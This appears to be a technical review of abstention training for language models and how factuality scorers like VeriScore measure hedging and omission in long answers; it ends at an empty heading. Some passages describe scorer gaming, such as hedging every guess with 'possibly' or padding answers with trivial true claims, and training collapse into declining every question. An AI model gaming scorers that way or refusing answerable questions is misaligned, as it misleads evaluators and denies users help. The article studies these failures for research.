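# From Short Answers to Long Text: Does Training Language Models to Abstain Carry Over?

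## Saying "I don't know" to one question and inside a paragraph

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting it fragment by fragment. It also learns facts from the huge body of text it is trained on, some more reliably than others. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong. But when someone's birthday appears only once in the training text, in an obituary, a model will often give a plausible but false date. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

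One remedy is abstention, which means declining to assert something. Most work on training models to abstain uses short-form questions, which have one checkable answer of a few words. But people also ask models for biographies, explanations and reports. These long-form answers make many factual claims, only some of which the model can get right. A model that has learned to say "I don't know" when asked for someone's birthday won't necessarily leave the birthday out when writing that person's biography. If it does leave it out, the behaviour has transferred to a kind of task that the training data did not contain.

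Models need this training partly because of how developers grade them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* examined ten popular evaluations and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". In those nine, answering "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but not lower it.

### Finding out what a model knows

Different models know different facts, so the usual method starts by testing the model. Because a model's output is partly random, it can answer the same question differently each time. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) sampled 256 responses to every training question and marked the question as outside the model's knowledge if none was correct. To build a standard baseline, they replaced the reference answer to each such question with "I don't know", left the other answers unchanged, and trained the model on the result. R-Tuning,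 an older variant, keeps every reference answer and adds a statement of certainty. According to *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), the model learns to follow the answer with "I am sure" or "I am unsure", depending on whether it answered that question correctly before training.

*UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that pairs short questions with long ones, also requires only one correct answer to count a fact as known, but it asks five times rather than the 256 used by Wei and colleagues. A fact that the model produces one time in a hundred has a 92% chance of appearing at least once in 256 answers, but a 5% chance in five. Wei and colleagues' procedure would therefore nearly always count the fact as known, and *UNCLE*'s would nearly always count it as unknown. A "known" fact in this literature is one that passed a particular study's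 threshold, and the model may still get it wrong almost every time a user asks.

### Training on the labels

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest way to use these labels. It gives the model a question and the desired response, then adjusts the model's weights to make that response more likely. The desired response is the correct answer for a known fact and "I don't know" for an unknown one.

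Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same question, one preferred and one rejected. Its most common form, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) explains that when a fact is unknown to the model, the preferred response expresses uncertainty and the rejected one is a wrong answer.

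Reinforcement learning trains a model on rewards for its own responses instead of giving it example responses to copy. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several responses to a question, a grader gives each a reward, and training makes responses with above-average rewards for the group more probable and those below average less probable. Formally, each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

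What the model learns then depends on the reward. Wei and colleagues consider a group of two responses, one that declines to answer and one that is wrong. If a correct answer earns +1 and anything else earns −1, both responses score −1, which is also the average, so the model doesn't change. A three-way reward gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. The average is now −0.5, so the response that declined becomes more probable. If the group also includes a correct response, the average rises to 0, and the response that declined is neither reinforced nor discouraged.

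*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods on one small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using questions from the NaturalQuestions dataset. The figures are percentages of all questions.

| Method | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 |
| SFT on correct answers | 40.0 | 0.0 | 60.0 |
| SFT with "I don't know" labels | 24.8 | 56.8 | 18.4 |
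| DPO | 28.7 | 30.7 | 40.6 |
| GRPO, right-or-wrong reward | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 |
| GRPO, three-way reward | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 |

Training that rewards only correct answers eliminated abstention. The relabelled SFT data restored it, but the model lost more than a third of the answers it used to get right. The three-way reward did better on both counts, but early in training many groups contain only wrong answers and refusals, and in those groups refusals always get the higher reward. Gao and colleagues found that this can lead a model to decline every question, at which point all the rewards in a group are equal and learning stops. Their own method rewards abstention only when no response in the group is correct, and it delays much of the pressure to abstain until the model has practised answering.

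It is less clear how often the collapse happens. Gao and colleagues trained another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with the three-way reward, and it ended up declining 83% of NaturalQuestions and answering 11.9% correctly. Wei and colleagues report 23.5% correct with the same model, reward and benchmark, so the rest of the training set-up evidently matters a good deal. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) finds that over-abstention under rewards of this type can be temporary or permanent.

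### When declining beats guessing

Under the three-way reward, a model scores best on average by answering only when its chance p of being right is above one half. Answering earns +1 with probability p and −1 with probability 1 − p, which averages to 2p − 1, while declining earns 0. Over a hundred questions on which the model has a 30% chance of being right, guessing scores 30 − 70 = −40 on average, and saying "I don't know" every time scores 0. At 60%, guessing scores +20 on average, so the model should answer.

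A heavier penalty for mistakes raises the threshold for answering. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes stating a threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake, so that answering is worthwhile exactly when p exceeds t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. The right threshold depends on the use, and would be different for a hospital than for a pub quiz. But training usually fixes one penalty in advance, and *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that a model trained this way has only a single operating point.

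### K2-Horizon's abstention data

*K2-Horizon*, the November 2026 technical report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, is a current example. Its pipeline for abstention data has three stages, which differ from the usual method.

Passage collection gathers text from openly licensed public sources, with a target number of passages for each domain, and records where and when each passage was obtained. In grounded question generation, a language model writes six questions from each passage, each with a short answer and a supporting quotation. Filters reject questions that give away their answer or rely on phrases such as "according to the passage", and a rejected question gets up to two rewrites. A further check confirms that the passage supports the answer. In the last stage, abstention review, a language model decides whether each question keeps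 its answer or gets the label [IDK]. Questions about a product's calories or undated current statistics get [IDK] because their answers depend on a particular source or moment. Questions about general facts or clearly dated historical facts keep their answers.

Up to this point, the team has not tested what any model knows. An obscure but well-dated fact keeps its answer even if a model never produces it. The team then samples four responses to each question under a prompt that permits declining, keeps the fully correct responses and the refusals, and discards the rest. If a model cannot recall the obscure fact, any examples that survive will be refusals, so this step reintroduces something like the known/unknown distinction.

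The reinforcement learning stage has a similar mixture of aims. Half of its abstention prompts have answers and half carry the [IDK] label. Where there is an answer, a correct response receives a reward of 1, a refusal 0.25 and a mistake 0, so answering has the higher expected reward once the chance of being right exceeds one quarter. Where the label is [IDK], a refusal receives 1 and any attempt 0. But the model isn't given the label. Suppose its answer is certain to be right if the question has one, and the probability of an [IDK] label is q. Answering then gets an average reward of 1 − q and refusing gets q + 0.25(1 − q), so refusing is better when q exceeds 3/7. The reward therefore trains the model to recognize the type of question labeled [IDK] as well as gaps in its own knowledge.

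The team tested the models on *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of short factual questions drawn from authoritative sources in fields such as law and health. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get fully right. For the largest K2-Horizon model, the rate was 84.9% before reinforcement learning and 79.2% in the version specialised for instruction following and abstention. It fell to 65.1% after the team merged that version with models specialised in other fields, and to 25.3% in the released model, after a last round of supervised fine-tuning. Accuracy barely changed, from 23.5% to 23.0%, so the model learned to abstain more often without learning more facts. The abstention reward by itself explains only a small part of the drop in hallucination rate.

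Other models have gone further, and abstention now works rather well, at least on single questions. When Artificial Analysis released its *AA-Omniscience* benchmark in 2025, the best net score (correct minus incorrect answers, on a scale from −100 to 100) was 4.8. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 revision, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. The revision removed questions that had become too easy, so the comparison probably understates the progress.

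### Confidence as a number

A model can state how likely its answer is to be right instead of declining outright. Calibration is how closely that stated confidence matches how often the model is right. If a model is well calibrated, about seventy out of a hundred answers given at 70% confidence should be correct. Suppose a model gives four answers, two with a confidence of 0.9 and two with 0.6. Both answers at 0.9 are right, but only one of the answers at 0.6 is. Three common measures evaluate these answers in different ways.

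- Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. The gaps are 0.1 (0.9 against 1.0) and 0.1 (0.6 against 0.5), so the ECE is 0.1. Lower is better.
- The Brier score is the average squared distance between the confidence and the outcome, counting right as 1 and wrong as 0. Here it is (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.16 + 0.36)/4 = 0.135, and again lower is better.
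- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a right answer picked at random has a higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting half. Here it is 2.5/3, or about 0.83. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Now suppose the model's confidence had been 0.75 for every answer. Since three of its four answers are right, its ECE would be a perfect 0, but its Brier score would worsen to 0.19 and its AUROC would drop to 0.5. The model would be calibrated, but its confidence scores would not help identify the wrong answer. This distinction will matter for long text, where the task is to separate doubtful claims from sound ones.

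The reward can also depend on the model's stated confidence. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence. This formula comes from averaging an answer-or-decline reward over all confidence thresholds between 0 and 1. A user can choose a threshold afterwards and treat any answer with lower confidence as a refusal.

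### The same fact in a paragraph

Suppose a model is asked to "Write a short biography of the hydrologist Marta Elling", a person invented for this example. Repeated short-form questions have already shown what the model can recall about her. It gets her nationality and employer right every time, and it names the prize she won correctly in four tries out of ten. It never gets her year of birth right, giving a different year each time.

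Asked for the year alone, the model has one decision to make and an obvious place to express it. Training formats often fix that place. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, who study questions that lack the information needed for an answer, require "I don't know" to stand in the same marked box that would otherwise hold the answer. A biography has no such box. The year of birth is one claim among perhaps twenty, all of different certainty, and the model has at least four ways of dealing with it:

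- **Whole-answer refusal:** the model replies that it has no reliable information about Marta Elling, and withholds the nationality and employer along with the year.
- **Omission:** the biography opens with her work and never mentions when she was born.
- **Hedge:** the biography includes words such as "she was possibly born in the 1950s, but I am not sure of the year".
- **False assertion:** "Elling was born in 1953."

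The threshold for a single question works poorly when applied to the whole biography. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* first treats such a response as wrong if it contains any falsehood, though it adds that degrees of error would be more natural. By that standard, a biography with twenty independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, has only a 36% chance of being right. Because that is below one half, a model following the threshold would refuse to write the biography, even though nineteen of the twenty claims would be correct on average. The model therefore has to decide whether to abstain on each claim separately, and its answers have to be scored the same way.

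If transfer succeeds, a model trained only on short questions will still state Elling's nationality and employer, but will no longer give a year of birth as fact. The prize is a harder case because, at 40% confidence, the three-way reward favours leaving it out, but a reader might well prefer a hedge, which that reward does not include. Omission also leaves the reader unable to tell whether the writer didn't know a fact or thought it too dull to include. A single good biography would prove little, because plenty of biographies leave out the year of birth anyway. Testing for transfer requires giving the same model many requests before and after training, and checking that it has not simply started to write less.

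Yang and colleagues' benchmark makes that comparison easier by naming the required facts in the request, so any omission is visible. Each fact also has its own short question. The benchmark classifies facts as known or unknown, and the model's answer on each as correct, incorrect or uncertain. If abstention training transfers, the model should express uncertainty about unknown facts it previously got wrong, and still answer correctly on known ones. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, training on long answers helped with short questions, but training on short questions did not help with long answers.

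## How a long answer is split into claims and scored

Unlike a request in the *UNCLE* benchmark, "Tell me about Marta Elling" doesn't list the facts that the answer must contain, so a scorer must first identify the claims in the biography. Most current scorers follow a procedure that the FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore projects developed in 2023 and 2024. A language model breaks the answer into claims, a search gathers evidence on each one, a second model decides whether the evidence supports it, and a formula turns the verdicts into a score. Several choices in this procedure affect whether a model gets any credit for admitting what it doesn't know.

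### From paragraph to claims

Sentences are too large to score as single claims. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found in *FActScore* that sentences in biographies written by ChatGPT held 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. They therefore used atomic facts, which are short sentences with one piece of information each. For example, "Elling, a Norwegian hydrologist, was born in 1953" becomes three claims, about her nationality, profession and year of birth.

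This works well for biographies, which consist largely of names, dates and jobs. In 2024, SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, extended the method to other subjects. It came with LongFact, a set of prompts written by GPT-4 on 38 topics. But SAFE kept FActScore's extraction prompt almost unchanged, and Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found in *VERISCORE* that it extracted claims such as "3.2 is a number". A model can also earn credit several times for what is nearly one fact. From a description of Longwood House, SAFE extracted four overlapping claims: that the house is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best, and one of the best in the world.

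The scorer VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims. Each claim describes a single event or state, with any details of time and place needed to identify it. Opinions, advice and fiction yield no claims. In 360 comparisons between VeriScore's and SAFE's claim lists, annotators preferred SAFE's only 26 times.

When a claim keeps its details, one wrong detail makes the whole claim count as wrong. If Elling joined the institute in a different year, "Elling joined the institute in 1981" gets no points. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) scores the core statement and each detail separately, so the same sentence would get one point out of two.

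Each claim also has to make sense by itself, since the search and the verifying model aren't given the paragraph it came from. FActScore has no step for this and can leave a claim that begins with "His". SAFE rewrites vague claims in a separate step, while VeriScore gives the extractor up to three sentences before the current sentence and one after.

A true statement can be scored as false if the extractor drops its context. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example of a man named John Smith who supports government regulations during a podcast about electric vehicles. If the extractor shortens this to "John Smith supports government regulations", a search may find that he opposes regulation in health care, and the claim may be judged false even though the original sentence was true. One of the paper's tests for an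 extractor is entailment, which means that if the original text is true, the extracted claim must be true as well. An extractor that removes the hedge from "Elling was possibly born in 1953" fails this test, because the original can be a fair statement even if she was born in 1955, but "Elling was born in 1953" would then be false.

### From claims to verdicts

FActScore checks each claim against Wikipedia, so it measures whether Wikipedia supports the claim rather than whether the claim is true. SAFE and VeriScore search Google instead. VeriScore uses the claim itself as the query and gives the verifying model the titles and snippets of up to ten results.

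A claim counts as supported only if the evidence covers every part of it. VeriScore labels all other claims "unsupported", whether the evidence contradicts them or leaves them unresolved. In a sample of 320 claims labelled by hand, Song and colleagues found that the search results supported 55%, contradicted fewer than 3% and left 42% unresolved. So "unsupported" usually means that the search found no decisive evidence, and a true claim too obscure for the search to confirm gets the same label as a made-up one. This complicates the study of abstention, because models are also most likely to get obscure facts wrong.

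| | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts | Every statement | Every statement, then removes those it deems irrelevant | Verifiable events and states |
| Makes claims self-contained | No | By rewriting them afterwards | During extraction |
| Evidence | Wikipedia | Google Search | Google Search |
| Main score | Precision, refusals excluded | F1 at K | F1 at K |

VeriScore is still a standard choice. For example, *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses it as the primary measure, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

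### Precision, recall at K and F1 at K

Let T be the number of claims in an answer and S the number that the evidence supports. Factual precision is

P = S/T.

A model's FActScore is its average precision over the prompts it doesn't refuse outright. In Min and colleagues' hand-labelled data, ChatGPT refused 14.2% of the prompts and scored 58.3%. If each refusal had counted as zero, the score would have been 50.0%.

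Precision by itself favours saying little. Min and colleagues show a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but never explains how she came to be queen. SAFE therefore combined precision with a form of recall. Nobody can list every true statement about a person, so recall at K compares the number of supported claims with a target K:

R(K) = min(S/K, 1).

F1 at K is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either is low:

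F1(K) = 2 × P × R(K) / (P + R(K)), or 0 if S = 0.

The choice of K is somewhat arbitrary. SAFE bases it on the answer lengths people prefer. VeriScore uses the median number of claims in the answers of all the models being compared, which was 26 for biographies and 11 for a set of ordinary chatbot conversations. The choice can have a large effect on the score. *HalluLens*, a 2025 benchmark paper, reports LongFact scores for GPT-4 Turbo of 95.0 at K = 64 and 66.4 at K = 178.

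When S is no greater than K, the formula simplifies to 2S/(T + K). Suppose a model could add one more claim, with probability p of being supported. The claim raises expected precision only if p is greater than the current precision, so if every claim so far is supported, any doubt about the next one lowers expected precision. The claim raises expected F1 at K if p is greater than S/(T + K), which is half the current F1 and so never more than one half. While S is below K, F1 at K can therefore reward claims that are more likely to be false than true. Once S reaches K, more claims can't improve recall, and only precision matters.

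### One biography, several scores

Suppose a model writes a biography of Marta Elling that makes ten claims. The evidence supports six of them, including those about her nationality and employer. It doesn't support the other four, which give her year of birth, her birthplace, the date of her doctorate and the name of her prize. The table shows the scores for this biography and several alternatives, with K = 10.

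| Version | S | T | Precision | Recall at 10 | F1 at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Four unsupported claims omitted | 6 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Four hedged, extractor drops them | 6 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Four hedged, extractor strips the hedges | 6 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Four hedged, extractor keeps the hedges, verifier rejects the claims | 6 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
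| Four hedged, extractor keeps the hedges, verifier accepts the claims | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Whole-answer refusal | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Original plus four true claims | 10 | 14 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

Omitting the four claims improves both precision and F1, but the model would raise F1 more by keeping them and adding four true statements, even trivial ones. F1 also differs slightly from the rewards used in short-form training. Under the three-way reward, the model does better to leave out Elling's prize, which it gets right 40% of the time. Adding the prize to the six supported claims, however, would raise expected F1 slightly, from 0.750 to 0.753, so a model that transferred its short-form habits perfectly would score slightly lower on F1.

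The same hedged biography can score 0.60, 0.75 or 1.00, depending on how the extractor and the verifying model handle hedges. If the extractor drops hedged claims, hedging a claim affects the score in the same way as omitting it. If the extractor strips the hedges, the model being scored gets no credit for them. If it keeps them, the verifying model might reject "Elling was possibly born in 1953" because the date is wrong, or accept it because "possibly" commits the writer to so little. If it accepts such sentences, a model could get a perfect score by adding "possibly" to every guess.

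Real extractors can mix these policies. The extraction prompt in *TriQua* keeps words such as "may" in the claim but excludes speculation introduced by "I believe" and statements about what the model cannot find. The extractor would send "Elling may have been born in 1953" to the verifier and drop "I could not find Elling's year of birth". Both sentences express much the same gap in knowledge, but only the first can lower the score.

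Sometimes a model is marked down for saying that little is known, even when it doesn't guess. PerplexityAI, a system that searches the web, wrote in a biography of Zamfir Arbore that his life was not well documented and that little information about him was available. In Min and colleagues' data, this statement is labeled "Not-supported", just as a wrong date would be.

The measures disagree most when a model refuses to answer. Suppose a model writes ten-claim biographies of ten people, with 90% precision for five of them and 30% for the other five. Its average precision and its average F1 at 10 are both 0.60. If it then refuses to write about the five people it knows less well, its FActScore rises to 0.90, because refusals are excluded from the average. Its F1 falls to 0.45, because each refusal counts as zero. Readers cannot tell from either score that the refusals removed 15 correct claims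 and 35 incorrect ones.

### An audit of VeriScore

These examples assume that every verdict on a claim is correct. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption for VeriScore as part of a comparison of five training methods in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*. They scored answers to about 490 biography requests and 250 general factual requests from the Alpaca-Fact set.

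VeriScore counts any supported claim as correct, whether or not it addresses the request. For the models that gave full-length answers, filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on Alpaca-Fact. These drops are probably upper limits, because 99% of the claims the filter kept were relevant, but only 55% of those it removed were irrelevant.

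One of the irrelevant answers began with an abstention. Asked about a garden designer called Diego Suarez, a model replied that it wasn't sure it had any information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named several famous ones. The answer's factuality reward, which is the number of supported claims divided by one more than the total number of claims, was 0.93. All of that reward came from the general claims about garden designers, because the admission of ignorance alone would have earned nothing.

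The source of evidence made a bigger difference. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web, precision dropped by about twenty points for the models that wrote at length. For the untrained model, precision fell from 35% to 14%. The articles supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported, and the ranking of the models changed.

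*FactAlign* (2024) reported very little effect from replacing Google with Wikipedia in SAFE. The two findings may be compatible. *FactAlign*'s evidence includes correlations between its claim counts and SAFE's, which were 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported ones. Such correlations can stay high even if every score drops. Amatya and colleagues also searched only the subject's own article, a much narrower source than all of Wikipedia.

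Extraction is unstable too. Two scoring runs on the same responses produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the responses. Verification may be more stable. *ElementCheck* (2026), which describes a different scorer, repeated its verification stage three times on fixed input sentences, and the overall accuracy score varied by only a fraction of a point. But that score is an average, so individual verdicts may still have changed between runs.

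Smaller scoring conventions also affect the results. The untrained model's biographies scored 0.442 at K = 5 and 0.331 at K = 29, although the text was identical. One of the trained models usually answered in a single word, from which VeriScore often extracted no claims. Its precision on Alpaca-Fact was 0.101 when answers with no extracted claims counted as zero and 0.781 when Amatya and colleagues left them out.

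Finally, two of the authors labelled 300 claims by hand without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Both judged that 24 of them weren't claims. They agreed on 78% of the claims that both had labelled for support, which gave 203 consensus labels, and VeriScore matched 84% of those. When VeriScore accepted a claim, the consensus agreed 97% of the time, but when it rejected one, the consensus agreed only 65% of the time. The annotators judged from the retrieved evidence alone, so in the other 35% of rejections, that evidence did support the claim and the verifying model missed it.

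At these rates, VeriScore could greatly underestimate precision. Correcting the untrained model's 35% precision on biographies would give about 57%. This is only a rough calculation, because the sample deliberately balanced accepted and rejected claims and the consensus excludes claims on which the annotators disagreed. But such errors could mislead a study of abstention. If training leads a model to leave out true claims that VeriScore tends to reject, its measured precision will rise even though it makes no fewer false claims.

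The scores can still be used to compare averages. Using 157 ChatGPT biographies with human labels, Liu and colleagues found that VeriScore's precision correlated with the human scores at 0.88 to 0.89, depending on the underlying model. But the typical error on a single biography was about nine points, so detecting a change of two or three points requires many prompts and the same scoring set-up before and after training.

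### What a test of transfer must report

The first requirement is to report the number of claims. If a model's precision rises from 0.6 to 1.0, it may have gone from six supported claims out of ten to six out of six, as it would if transfer succeeded. It may also have gone to two out of two, dropping four supported claims along with the unsupported ones. Min and colleagues recommended in 2023 that researchers publish the average number of claims and the abstention rate alongside FActScore. In their results, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar precision, but GPT-4 made 61 claims per biography and declined 12% of requests, while ChatGPT made 37 and declined 16%.

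The abstention rate should count whole-answer refusals separately from answers that contain no extractable claims for other reasons, such as the one-word replies in the audit. Reporting the average score both with and without refusals also helps distinguish a model that has learned to refuse requests for biographies from one that leaves out particular facts.

Hedged claims need their own label so that the score doesn't depend on how the extractor handles them. *LoGU* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group as *UNCLE*, sorts claims into supported, refuted and uncertain, and computes factual accuracy from only the first two. The hedged version of Elling's biography would have six supported claims, none refuted and four uncertain, so its factual accuracy would be 1.

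To keep a model from scoring well by hedging everything, they also measure uncertain accuracy, the share of hedges that concern a specific detail the model doesn't know. They turn each hedged claim into a short-form question and count the hedge as justified if the model answers wrongly. Vague hedges, such as being unsure about someone's early life, don't count. The check works well for Elling's year of birth, which the model never gets right. For the prize, the model would answer correctly four times in ten, and a check based on a single answer would then count a reasonable hedge as unjustified.

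Omissions are harder to score because they leave nothing in the text to label. *Beyond Precision* (2026) offers one solution, which is to measure recall against a list of facts that a good answer should contain instead of a target number. It can also give more weight to the important facts. A missing year of birth would then lower the score, whereas under recall at K any other true claim would make up for it. But this recall falls by the same amount whether the model has left out a fact it knows or one it doesn't. Telling these cases apart also takes a short-form question for each fact, as in *UNCLE*.

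## What models trained on short questions do when they write paragraphs

A study that reports that abstention transfers may show only that it carries over to new questions. *UCPO* (2026), for example, describes a reinforcement learning method for abstention and finds that the behaviour transfers to the multiple-choice parts of AbstentionBench, a collection of questions that a model should decline. That test doesn't involve writing paragraphs. To isolate the effect of format, researchers need to test the same facts in short answers and in paragraphs, and Yang and colleagues built *UNCLE* for this purpose.

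### Short and long questions about the same facts

Yang and colleagues took their facts from Wikidata, a public database that records facts as properties of people and things. They chose 1,066 subjects in five domains: biographies, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases. The number of recorded properties varies widely between subjects. One long-form request is for a paragraph introducing the film *V for Vendetta*, including its running time, original language, production designer, producer, distribution format and awards. Six short-form questions cover the same facts one at a time. The dataset has about 4,000 long-form requests and more than 20,000 short-form questions.

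After the five tries used to sort facts into known and unknown, the model answers each question once more in each format. Both prompts include an instruction to express uncertainty about anything the model is unsure of. GPT-4o grades the answers by comparing them with Wikidata. In a hand check of 100 samples, GPT-4o's grading error rate was 5% for long answers and 3% for short ones.

Two of the benchmark's measures matter most here:

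- The unknown-to-uncertain rate (UUR) is the share of unknown facts about which the model expresses uncertainty.
- The known-to-correct rate (KCR) is the share of known facts that the model states correctly.

A model that hedged everything would have a UUR of 100% and a KCR of 0%, so neither rate means much without the other. Expression accuracy combines them into the share of all facts that the model either knows and states correctly or doesn't know and expresses with uncertainty.

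However, GPT-4o is instructed to count a fact as incorrect if a long answer never mentions it. If training taught a model to leave Marta Elling's year of birth out of her biography without comment, *UNCLE* would record no improvement. Its results therefore cover hedges and open admissions of ignorance, but could miss transfer when a model simply omits what it doesn't know.

### Models without abstention training

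Yang and colleagues first tested ten models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Although the prompts asked the models to express uncertainty, none did so for more than 6% of the facts it didn't know in either format. Those models are now old, and on short questions the best current ones decline to answer far more readily. But newer evidence suggests that asking for a longer answer can itself discourage abstention. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about images, replaced an instruction to give a short final answer with a request for a complete answer of several sentences. Accuracy hardly changed (54.6% against 55.4%), but the models abstained only 3.3% of the time, which the paper attributes to the new instruction.

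### The effect of short-form training

Yang and colleagues then trained two small models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, on short-form data, long-form data or a mixture of 30% short-form and 70% long-form. They trained each version with supervised fine-tuning on 40,000 examples and preference training on 20,000. The short-form data came from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and the preferred answer was a refusal wherever the model was unreliable. In the long-form data, the preferred answer was a paragraph that stated the correct claims and hedged the wrong ones. They also tried prompting with ten worked examples instead of training. All figures in the table are percentages.

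| Model and method | UUR, long | KCR, long | UUR, short | KCR, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 1.1 | 81.6 | 2.4 | 89.2 |
| Llama, ten examples in the prompt | 12.5 | 75.8 | 86.2 | 23.4 |
| Llama, short-form training | 13.4 | 73.7 | 38.6 | 79.5 |
| Llama, mixed training | 34.2 | 65.7 | 38.1 | 79.4 |
| Llama, long-form training | 40.7 | 57.6 | 71.3 | 61.0 |
| Mistral, untrained | 2.2 | 78.9 | 3.5 | 89.7 |
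| Mistral, ten examples in the prompt | 7.0 | 79.8 | 58.1 | 67.5 |
| Mistral, short-form training | 10.8 (probably 1.08) | 79.5 | 45.8 | 77.0 |
| Mistral, mixed training | 43.1 | 61.2 | 28.1 | 81.9 |
| Mistral, long-form training | 37.8 | 62.2 | 58.1 | 62.7 |

Short-form training raised Llama's long-form UUR by 12.3 percentage points, about 31% of the 39.6-point gain from long-form training. For Mistral, short-form training raised it by 8.6 points, or 24% of the 35.6-point gain from long-form training.

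Mistral's UUR of 10.8% is probably a misprint for 1.08%, though. The other rows for Mistral imply that about 41.6% of the facts were unknown to it. With a UUR of 10.8% and a KCR of 79.5%, its expression accuracy should be 50.9%, but the paper reports 47.0%. A UUR of 1.08% would give 46.9%, which is within rounding error. The paper's chart of how often each model was uncertain also shows the short-trained Mistral expressing uncertainty about only 0.6% of facts in its long answers, which fits 1.08% much better than 10.8%. If the decimal point is misplaced, short-form training gave Mistral none of the long-form gain, and its UUR fell slightly.

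Llama's tabulated figures are consistent with one another but not with the chart, which shows 40.1% of facts as uncertain in both formats after short-form training. That can't be right if the UUR is 13.4%, because the tabulated measures imply that Llama hedged about 11% of all facts in long answers and 24% in short ones, so at most 11% could be uncertain in both. The paper is also inconsistent about the chart's "U-C" category, which means uncertain in the short answer and certain in the long one in the caption, but the reverse in the discussion. It is safer to rely on the table for Llama, and the chart only weakly supports the correction to Mistral's figure.

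### Which facts the model hedged

A rise in UUR is less impressive if the model also starts hedging facts it used to get right. The published measures can be used to estimate what happened to every hundred facts. For Llama, the expression accuracy scores imply that 38.5 of them were unknown. After short-form training, it hedged 13.4% of these in long answers, or 5.2 facts. Unknown facts made up a reported 48.4% of its hedges, so it must have hedged 10.7 facts in all. Factual accuracy, the share of unhedged facts that are correct, gives the split between correct and incorrect facts among the rest. Rows may not add up to 100 because of rounding.

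| Llama, per 100 facts | Correct | Hedged | Wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers, untrained | 57 | 1 | 42 |
| Long answers, ten examples in the prompt | 54 | 8 | 39 |
| Long answers, short-form training | 51 | 11 | 39 |
| Long answers, mixed training | 45 | 23 | 32 |
| Long answers, long-form training | 38 | 26 | 36 |
| Short questions, untrained | 62 | 2 | 36 |
| Short questions, short-form training | 53 | 24 | 23 |
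| Short questions, long-form training | 40 | 50 | 10 |

On short questions, short-form training removed about twelve wrong answers, but also nine correct ones. In long answers, it removed only three wrong or missing facts and lost seven correct ones. Llama did hedge more in its paragraphs, but it chose what to hedge much less accurately than on short questions. In paragraphs, 48.4% of its hedges concerned unknown facts, compared with 62.6% on short questions and the 38.5% expected if it had hedged its paragraphs at random.

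In long answers, the prompt with ten examples did slightly better than short-form training, since it removed as many wrong or missing facts and fewer correct ones. It worked badly on short questions, where Llama expressed uncertainty about nearly everything. Still, the prompt needs no training, so it is a sensible baseline for claims that short-form training carries over to long answers.

Some of the correct facts were lost because the training labels and the test define a known fact differently. The short-form training data treats a fact as known only if the model gets it right in all ten tries, whereas *UNCLE* requires a correct answer in at least one of five tries. The model names Elling's prize correctly 40% of the time, so the training procedure would almost certainly label it as something to refuse, but *UNCLE* would classify it as known 92% of the time. A model that followed its training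 perfectly would lose points for declining to name the prize. This difference would affect both long and short answers, so it doesn't explain why hedging was less accurate in paragraphs.

Long-form training is also an imperfect standard for comparison. It produced the highest UUR for Llama's long answers, but it removed only six wrong or missing facts and lost nineteen correct ones, so expression accuracy rose only from 50.7% to 51.1%. Mixed training reached 53.6%, the best long-form result for Llama.

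### From long answers back to short questions

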